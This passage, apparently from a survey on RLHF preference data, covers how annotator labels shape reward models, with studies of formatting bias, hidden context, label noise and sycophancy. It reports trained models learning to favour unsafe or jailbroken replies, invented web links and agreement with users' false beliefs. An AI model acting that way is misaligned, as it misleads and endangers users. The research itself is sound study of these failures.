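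Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also built pairs that differ in one property. A language model rewrote a reply to exaggerate that property, for example by padding it or filling it with technical terms, and then rewrote the result to produce a plain version. Because the model had rewritten both versions, any traits it added were less likely to favour either one. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The team compared the majority choice on each pair with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork data and three commercial language models used as judges.

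These preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. They disagreed more than half of the time on vague replies and on jargon. Averaged over the five properties tested, people slightly disliked the versions that exaggerated a property (a correlation of −0.12 between the amount of the property and their choices), while a reward model tended to prefer them (+0.36).

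The gap is worrying, but it comes from extreme cases. One rewrite turns a sentence about healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", a phrase few chatbots would use unprompted. The gap may be smaller on ordinary replies.

Properties can also matter in combination. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra inputs: a reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly picked positive example above a randomly picked negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ten models given only the text scored below 0.74. With the extra inputs, the best reached 0.84. Each property had a weak effect on its own, so testing them one at a time could have suggested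 that none mattered much.

### Asking a model to write the rules

A list of candidates can only confirm or reject what its author thought of. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model propose the candidates instead. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model uses it to label pairs. The inverse problem is to start from the labels and find a constitution that would reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

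1. A language model looks at one pair and its label at a time and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering algorithm groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The method keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs. For every pair, it says which reply the rule favours or that the rule isn't relevant.
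5. The method drops rules that don't help to predict the labels, along with rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keeps the best few.

To test a constitution, researchers have a model label new pairs using only its rules, then count how often the model agrees with the original annotators. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people, a model with a constitution agreed with the annotators about as often as one told to pick the better reply. This is weak evidence that the rules are right, because the model's default preferences already mostly matched the annotators'.

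Flipping every label gives a more informative test, because the labels then conflict with the model's own preferences and it can only do well by following the rules. When the method was given 65 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. The method can therefore recover some preferences that differ from the model's own. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules, so the test also depends on how well the labelling model can follow rules that conflict with its preferences.

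Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data, so different sets of rules can fit the same labels about equally well. The 10% threshold can also lose information by removing a preference that matters only for a small set of dangerous requests.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, also asked a model for reasons, but used them to build a short list of what people want. GPT-4o listed reasons that could explain each vote in 18,319 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons. The team merged similar reasons and dropped categories that applied to less than 1% of the data, which left 21 categories. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%), accuracy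 (29%) and conciseness (15%).

The 21 categories reportedly capture over 89% of the variation in preferences. This figure measures the share of GPT-4o's written reasons that fit the categories, not how well the categories predict votes. GPT-4o was also given the winning reply and wrote reasons to explain that result, so a vote for the more thorough reply counts towards thoroughness, while a vote against it counts towards something else, such as conciseness. The 39% figure for thoroughness therefore doesn't show that thoroughness helps a reply win.

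As a check on GPT-4o's reasons, 50 online raters saw some of the pairs with the winner marked and picked likely reasons from a list. They chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, and "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. But the raters hadn't cast the original votes, so they could only infer the voters' reasons, as GPT-4o did.

### Finding the differences first

Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF ("What's In My Human Feedback?"), first finds ways the two replies differ without using the preference labels. It then tests which of those differences predict the annotators' choices.

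The method first uses an existing model to convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting reply B's embedding from reply A's gives a list that represents how the replies differ, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

To make the list readable, Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks called features. They allow 32 features per dataset, of which an average of four are active for each pair. They kept these numbers small because larger ones produced redundant features that were harder to interpret and barely improved predictions of the labels. A feature's value is positive if reply A has more of it, negative if reply B does, and zero if the feature is inactive. For the Great Wall pair, one active feature might be "corrects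 the user" and another "uses a formal tone".

A language model then writes a short description of what separates the replies in five pairs with a high value on a feature. A second model checks the description by picking which reply fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues call the correlation between these picks and the feature's values the description's fidelity. They discard descriptions whose correlation isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of features.

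Only now do the labels come in. For each feature $j$, WIMHF fits a logistic regression,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $a$, $b_j$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. Including $\ell$ stops a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer replies. It may also remove too much. If annotators like thorough replies and thoroughness takes words, some of that preference will show up as a preference for length.

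The results appear as changes in win rate. Each change is reply A's chance of winning when A has more of the property, minus its chance when B has more. Since the order of the replies is random, a change of −31 points means that the reply with more of the property wins about 34.5% of the time, not 19% as it would if the change were measured from 50%.

### How much the features explain

Across seven datasets, a regression on the 32 features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data from Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.766. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. They also achieved 84% of the improvement from a regression on the full embeddings, so most of the shortfall from the reward model comes from using embeddings, and relatively little from reducing them to 32 features.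 The unexplained third might include properties that matter a great deal in a few pairs.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose a reply, and WIMHF was not given these explanations. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the four features that were active for the same pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The difference is large, but a one-in-three match with inactive features suggests that the feature descriptions were broad or the model accepted loose matches. The test is also better evidence about measurable preferences than expressed ones, because a match shows that the annotator mentioned a real difference between the replies, not that WIMHF correctly estimated its effect on the choice.

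Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten properties from each method. After controlling for length and for the method's other nine properties, 43 of WIMHF's 50 properties significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. On Chatbot Arena, Inverse Constitutional AI did not identify the preferences for Markdown formatting and for unsafe replies. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where eight of its properties and four of WIMHF's remained significant when both sets were included in the same regression. The rules from Inverse Constitutional AI tend to be more general, so the two methods can complement each other.

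### Preferences that change sign between datasets

These are some of the larger effects that WIMHF found, with length held constant:

| Dataset | Property of the reply | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
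| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

The Reddit pairs are human comments, and the chosen one is the comment with at least twice as many upvotes.

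The preferences consistently favored direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, so the reply in paragraphs won only about a quarter of the time. Length was held constant, so the preference for structure is not just a preference for longer replies.

Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which reply showed more of a given property in up to 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM annotators disliked it more than any other property compared. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, but Community Alignment annotators disliked one. The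 effect of expressing uncertainty also varied by dataset.

Developers often train on several datasets at once. If responses with jokes win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size, the combined win rate is 50%, which looks like indifference to jokes. That rate can't show whether a model will learn from the prompts when a joke is welcome or learn an average that suits neither group of annotators.

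### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

The largest effect on Chatbot Arena was −31 points, for refusals. Movva and colleagues examined pairs with high values on this feature and found toxic requests that one model had correctly refused while the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply. Some of the refusals behind the effect could still have been needless refusals of harmless requests, which users would be right to reject.

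They then tested whether these pairs affect what a reward model learns. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature, trained a reward model on the altered data, and evaluated it on RewardBench 2. A model trained on the original labels got 8.9% of the safety questions right, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe replies. A model trained with 1,000 labels reversed got 46.2%. Scores on other tasks, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the margin of error.

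Reversing the labels gives stronger evidence than a regression coefficient, because the researchers changed the data and observed a different reward model. The result shows that WIMHF had found pairs with a large influence on safety scores. But reversing a label also adds a preference for refusing that the voters never expressed, so we can't tell from the 46.2% what the model would have learned without those pairs. The researchers didn't train a policy against the reward model.

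The same votes determine Chatbot Arena's public ranking of models. Recomputing the ranking with the reversed labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on its chess-style rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Style features inside a trained model

A regression on preference labels describes the data, but a policy trained on that data might learn something different. Researchers can look for what the policy learned by applying sparse autoencoders to its hidden representations.

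In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma 2 models and trained only a small adapter on UltraFeedback, using SimPO's loss. The adapter could only strengthen or weaken individual features at one layer, so everything it learned was a change to features with readable descriptions. A language model sorted the features by description. One group covered style, such as formatting and punctuation, and another, which the paper calls alignment features, covered ethics, safety and honesty.

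After training, style features made up a much larger share of the active features than before, and alignment features a share about half as large. To see which changes mattered, the team switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss, where lower is better:

| Loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
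| Changes to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without access to style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Per feature, switching off the style features raised the loss about 37 times as much as switching off the alignment features in the smaller model, and about six times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards style, as a proxy for quality, more than it rewards concepts like honesty.

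The experiment doesn't isolate honesty, which is only one part of the alignment group. The last row of the table also weakens the conclusion for the larger model. An adapter that couldn't touch style features still achieved about 96% of the reduction in loss, so that model may use style when it is available without needing it. (Some features outside the style group may also affect style, since the automatic sorting agreed only moderately with human labels.)

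The adapter also made the models' writing much worse. On AlpacaEval 2, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. Training without style features raised these scores to only 5.6% and 19%. Ordinary SimPO training doesn't cause such a large drop in the larger model, so it may not rely on the same features.

### Predicting what DPO will change

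In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict the effects of a full training run from the preference data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci, the open dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models. Before training, they used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in either the chosen or the rejected responses. They then compared the model's replies to Dolci prompts before and after training to check whether the same groups of features had changed.

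They made the predictions in two ways. The first was to start with a property of responses, such as a religious topic or a refusal, and find the parts of the dataset where annotators favoured it. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different features changed. The second was to start with a kind of prompt and compare the chosen and rejected responses to it. This can separate a preference for refusing dangerous requests from a preference for refusing ordinary ones, which an average over the dataset would mix together. These predictions accounted for 58% of the variation. Many of these groups of prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect on the model can be hard to detect.

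The property-based predictions included heavy formatting and compliance with unsafe requests. After DPO, all four models tested (7 to 70 billion parameters) complied with harmful requests more often and refused fewer harmless ones. Likelihood displacement can also reduce refusals, so the drop alone wouldn't show that the labels favoured compliance, but the analysis had found that preference in the pairs before training.

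The prompt-based search found narrower habits, such as adding invented web links to replies on sensitive topics and going along with speculative physics claims. Both became more common after DPO.

### Why a model may learn the wrong property

Movva and colleagues warn that their features predict choices but may not cause them. For example, the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment may reflect a dislike of irrelevant replies rather than hostility to environmentalism. The user had usually asked about something else, and one reply brought up the environment anyway. Of the annotators, 75% described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

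Unless the dataset also has pairs in which sustainability is relevant, a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of it, even in a reply to someone who asked how to cut their carbon emissions.

The descriptions are also approximate. With 300 test pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass the fidelity check, although Movva and colleagues say most descriptions scored well. A feature described as "refuses user's request" might also respond to apologies or short replies. Movva and colleagues advise treating each description as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so their results provide little evidence of how much annotators valued accuracy on those questions.

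Small preferences can also grow when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o infer which properties explained each label, choosing from five options in each of five categories, such as style and tone. Over several rounds in which the model generated new pairs and then trained on them, the mix of properties moved steadily away from the original mix. The model produced more replies with the favoured properties, and the automatic labels favoured them again. But GPT-4o had to pick an option in every category, even when the two replies didn't differ in it, so some of the reasons it recorded can't have been measurable preferences.

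Developers can't always remove an unwanted preference once they find it. When Bhalla and colleagues changed the training to discourage one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, the model used less of the other kinds as well. They also filtered out examples of a questionable type of fan fiction that DPO had made more common, but the model still became more likely to write it. They suspect that the model had already learned to write it from a larger set of examples in the earlier fine-tuning, and that DPO on related but acceptable stories was enough to strengthen the tendency.

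## What a preference label says about the annotator and the setting

A property of the replies can predict the labels in a dataset, but the labels also depend on who made them and under what conditions. Most datasets record neither. Training fits one score per reply to the choices of many people, and if those people want different things, it's unclear what the score measures.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

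Suppose 100 annotators compare the correction and the agreement in the Great Wall example. Sixty slightly prefer the agreement, because the user asked for a line and got one. Forty strongly prefer the correction, because they imagine repeating the myth to an audience that knows better. Say the majority gets 1 point more satisfaction from the agreement, and the minority gets 5 points more from the correction. Average satisfaction is then 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points higher with the correction.

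If everyone always picks the reply they prefer, the correction wins 40% of the comparisons, and a reward model scores it 0.41 below the agreement. If the minority preferred the correction by only 1 point instead of 5, the labels would be the same, but the average preference would favour the agreement by 0.2 points. No training method can distinguish these two populations from the labels alone.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the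 grant.

They prove that comparisons can't always recover the order of replies by average satisfaction. The learned order does match that order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each reply independently. In the Great Wall example, the variation isn't independent because the people who dislike the agreement also value the correction.

Real annotators are less consistent, which helps a little. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that each type of person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. The sixty then pick the agreement only 73.1% of the time, while the forty pick the correction 99.3% of the time. Strong feelings now affect the labels, because people with strong feelings choose more consistently:

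| Annotators | Correction's win rate | Learned score gap | Average satisfaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer the agreement by 1, 40% the correction by 5; no inconsistency | 40.0% | −0.41 | +1.40 |
| The same people, choosing by Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | +0.24 | +1.40 |
| 60% prefer the correction by 2.54, 40% the agreement by 5; choosing by Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | +0.24 | −0.48 |

(Both gaps are the correction's value minus the agreement's.)

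The populations in the last two rows produce the same labels, although one is better off with the correction and the other with the agreement. The effect of stronger feelings on the labels also levels off quickly. If the minority in the second row cared ten times as much, the correction's win rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

### An average win rate

With more than two replies, the learned score has a simple interpretation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it puts replies in the same order as their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

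$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible replies, and $P$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$ across all annotators. The Borda count is therefore a reply's average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each reply any score. The three replies in the earlier cycle received the same score because their average win rates were equal.

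A win rate depends on the opponents. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward follows the Borda count against whatever alternatives the developer sampled, and that IPO has the same property. Here is their example with the Great Wall replies filled in. Half of the annotators belong to each group:

| | Group A's score | Group B's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
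| Agreement | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Question | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the question makes up 2% of the sampled replies, and the correction and the agreement split the rest, DPO ranks the agreement highest. At 4%, it ranks the correction highest. The correction and the agreement almost tie, but the correction beats the question 57.5% of the time and the agreement beats it only 52.0%. Sampling the question more often therefore helps the correction, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. The numbers are chosen to sit close to a tie, so most datasets won't be this sensitive, but the effect remains with unlimited data and full coverage of the replies.

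The same rule can favour a compromise that nobody strongly wants. In another example, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries give the lowest average satisfaction, yet they win 50.3% of comparisons against either long or short ones.

The Borda count may be at least as good a target as average satisfaction. Averaging only makes sense if one person's points are comparable with another's, and it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The Borda count limits that influence, but it also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, since marking down a strong rival can help their favourite.

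Developers who want something other than a Borda count need to know more about who made the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels aren't enough to identify the ranking by average satisfaction, but they also derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only pairs of labels from the same person. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives instead of using a single score, and looks for policies that can't do better on one objective without doing worse on another.

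### Whether annotators noticed the property

Suppose annotators all want the same thing, and a regression shows that they tend to choose replies with caveats. To conclude that the labels encode a preference for caveats, we have to assume that the annotators noticed the caveats, that the caveats affected their choice, and that the annotators would choose the same way on another occasion or under another instruction.

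In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured what annotators read. They blurred all the text in 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, so annotators had to move the mouse over words to see them. Three people judged each pair. Annotators rarely skipped the beginning of a reply, but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped more words in rejected replies (about 22 on average) than in chosen ones (about 16), which suggests that they often gave up on a reply once it looked worse.

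If the rejected reply had a useful caveat in its last sentence, the annotator may never have read it, but the label would still count against it. WIMHF and a reward model both process the whole reply, so they can't distinguish a caveat that annotators disliked from one they didn't read.

The blurring slows people down, so it may cause some of the skipping. Annotators who disagreed had read about the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% and 58%). So skipping doesn't necessarily make the choice less reliable, even if it makes the reasons harder to infer.

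### Whether the property affected the choice

One way to find out what matters to annotators is to ask them. In PRISM, participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and safety. They then scored replies to their own prompts from 1 to 100, with up to four models answering each opening prompt. Chen and Zheng compared the two kinds of answer for 1,396 participants and 29,347 replies from 21 models. They estimated how many rating points went with an increase of one standard deviation in each property, comparing replies to the same prompt:

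| Property of the reply | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer wording | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Words expressing caution | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Length, which the survey had not mentioned, had the largest effect. In later turns, where both replies came from the same model, its effect fell to 1.84 points but remained the largest.

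People's stated priorities barely predicted how much weight the text measure of each quality had in their scores. When someone rated a quality one standard deviation more important than other qualities, the weight of its text measure was only 0.09 rating points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

Most of the text measures were poor, so this doesn't show that people misjudge their own values. For factuality, Chen and Zheng counted numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual people found a reply. They then replaced the text measures with other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the reply. The average gain was then 0.93 points, so people did reward the qualities they said they valued, at least as other people perceived them.

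Length also affected, or at least correlated with, how people perceived those qualities, and longer replies seemed more factual to them. A preference for factuality and a preference for length may therefore describe the same choices. Because nobody checked the facts, the study can't show whether the longer replies were more accurate. Asking people why they chose a reply doesn't settle this either, because their reasons closely followed how well they thought the reply did on the quality in question (a standardised association of 0.55) and had little to do with its measured length (0.03).

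More concrete statements were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. But knowing about these requests barely helped to predict which reply someone would rate higher. A model trained on everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's requests and other written feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model of the whole group, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

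He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, found larger gains from personal information. They collected 4,200 judgments on HH-RLHF pairs from 32 trained annotators, who could also answer "neutral". A language model whose prompt included examples of an annotator's earlier judgments, some with spoken explanations, predicted that person's choices up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than a model that had seen no human judgments. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the task rather than the annotator's preferences.

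They also found that annotators had stable habits in how often they answered "neutral". Those who did so often when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness (a correlation of 0.73, though only ten people did both tasks). The tie-aware losses described earlier treat a tie as evidence that two replies are close in quality, but some ties may instead come from annotators who seldom commit to a choice.

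### Whether they would choose the same way again

In de Langis and colleagues' study, new annotators given similar instructions matched the original HH-RLHF label 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also agreed only modestly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If both answers are equally common, that alpha means two annotators agree on about five of every eight pairs.

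Different people may disagree because they want different things, so a better test is to ask the same person twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with a moral question in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients' details in a new order. Depending on the pair, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs.

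These 404 people, out of 1,410 who took part, passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions, so they were probably more careful than most. We can't tell from the study how often people change their minds about chatbot replies. It could be more or less often than in the study.

Not all of the changes looked like noise. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which it was.

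The instruction can matter even more than the day. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each half and on both together. They tested the models on held-out helpfulness labels, and on pairs in which one reply was safe and the other had fallen for a jailbreak, a prompt written to trick a model into giving harmful content:

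| Training labels | Matches helpfulness labels | Prefers the jailbroken reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels did no better than chance at predicting which reply annotators found more helpful. The conversations in the two halves differ too, so the instruction may not account for all of this. Even so, a preference learned under one instruction can be useless for predicting choices under another. (Preferences for jokes and informality also reverse between datasets.)

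A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which instruction produced which label. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained models that give each reply a range of scores instead of one, with a wide range if the labels conflict. They then ranked replies by the bottom of their range, so that a reply scores well only if it does well under both instructions. In the better of two versions, this reduced the preference for jailbroken replies to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's.

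### Why more labels don't remove shared errors

One could argue that annotators' individual lapses, such as skipping a caveat, labeling while tired or misreading the prompt, cancel out over the thousands of labels in a large preference dataset.

Independent labeling mistakes usually don't change which reply the reward model ranks higher. Suppose careful annotators would choose a reply that offers a correction over one that doesn't 70% of the time, and a random 10% of labels are flipped. The correction then wins 66% of comparisons. Collecting more labels won't restore the 70% rate, but the correction still wins most comparisons, so the reward model still ranks the two replies correctly.

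Errors that annotators share are different. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula. Let $p_0$ be the chance of choosing a reply under normal conditions. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from conditions that change this chance by δ, the average over all labels is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias caused by the labeling conditions. Suppose a response that corrects the user would normally beat one that agrees with them 51% of the time, but annotators made 20% of the labels under conditions that lower the correction's chances by 15 percentage points. Its average win rate is then 0.51 − 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.48. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 points, so either response could win the majority. With 10,000 labels, it is about half a point, so the dataset will almost certainly show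 that annotators prefer the response that agrees.

Training can amplify a small shift like this. A drop from 51% to 48% changes the fitted score gap by −0.12. With β = 0.1, that change multiplies the odds of the correction over the agreement by $e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.30, in the best policy under the RLHF objective.

Annotators who work for the same company under the same conditions may also make correlated choices. Correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the dataset less informative than its size suggests. Nobody has measured this correlation. If it were 0.1 within groups of 200, labels from 1,000 annotators would be about as informative as labels from 48 independent annotators.

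Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that long periods of reading distressing material may affect annotators' state of mind and lead them to share a preference for replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. They present a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no data from annotators. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot replies. Their proposed pilot would measure the style of replies from three published versions of one model, and they acknowledge that it couldn't show whether the annotators' state of mind had caused any differences.

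Annotators in the reading study tended to skip the end of a reply, which is a better-documented example of a possible shared error. If caveats usually come at the end, collecting more labels in the same way will still undercount their value. An AI judge could be worse, since one model labels every pair and may bias every label in the same way.

Developers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts held-out labels, but this wouldn't reveal the problem. Those labels normally come from the same annotators under the same conditions, so a model that has learned a shared error scores well for reproducing it. To find the error, a developer has to change the condition that might cause it and compare the labels. For example, the developer could ask some annotators questions about the end of each reply before they choose.

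## Honesty and agreement with the user

One bias that annotators might share is a preference for replies that agree with the user. This bias is hard to measure because agreeing is often the right thing to do.

### Agreement, accuracy and honesty

A reply is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A tour guide who gives a wrong date in good faith is honest but inaccurate. Agreement is warranted when the user is right ("The Earth orbits the Sun") or when the choice is theirs to make ("I'd rather open with a joke"). Sycophancy is agreement with a claim or self-assessment that needed correction or qualification, such as writing the Great Wall line without comment.

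If a user's talk claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a reply that praises the talk's structure and leaves out the error can be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true. A model that would make the same false claim to any user, whatever they believed, is just mistaken. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) exclude such mistakes and count as sycophancy only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled in their message.

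To call a reply dishonest, we'd also need to know how the model would have answered if the user hadn't stated the myth. If it answers correctly about the Wall when asked neutrally, and wrongly only after the user states it, that suggests dishonesty. Annotators see only the finished replies, so their labels can't distinguish a dishonest reply from a mistaken one. Studies of the labels therefore measure agreement with wrong claims, which is related to dishonesty but not the same.

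### Early evidence from the labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants. To look for a cause, they used a regression to predict which replies annotators preferred in HH-RLHF from a set of features of the replies. Annotators were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant. Optimising Claude 2 harder against a reward model also strengthened some forms of sycophancy.

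A regression coefficient averages over all the conversations, so it can't show how much of this preference came from users who were wrong. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2026) examined a social form of sycophancy, excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. In four preference datasets, it was slightly more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones.

### Checking whether the user was right

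*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an automatic grader to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy. A language model first identifies the user's claims and labels the validity of each. The study's example of an invalid claim is that the Great Wall is visible from space. Other labels cover unsupported claims, claims on which experts disagree, religious or value-based claims, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. The grader also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

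It then places the reply on a seven-step scale of agreement, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A reply that leaves out a relevant objection scores 4, higher than a neutral reply. Finally, fixed rules combine the two judgments. Endorsing an invalid claim, or failing to challenge it, counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

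The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 replies. In all of the other 24, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. The judges also wrote the study and had discussed their disagreements first, so independent judges might have matched the grader less often.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made a claim. Their main measure is the agreement gap, the share of pairs in which the chosen reply is more agreeable minus the share in which it is less agreeable. The last column of this table follows from the others:

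| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen more agreeable | Equal | Chosen less agreeable | Gap (points) | Chosen more agreeable, when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gap depends on how often the two replies in a pair differ in agreement with the user, and on which reply annotators choose when they differ. HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena only because more of its pairs differ. Community Alignment has fewer differing pairs, which fits with its replies all coming from one model, but its annotators were also close to indifferent when the replies did differ.

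### Where the preference for agreement appears

Splitting the pairs by the kind of claim gives a more mixed picture. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
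| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
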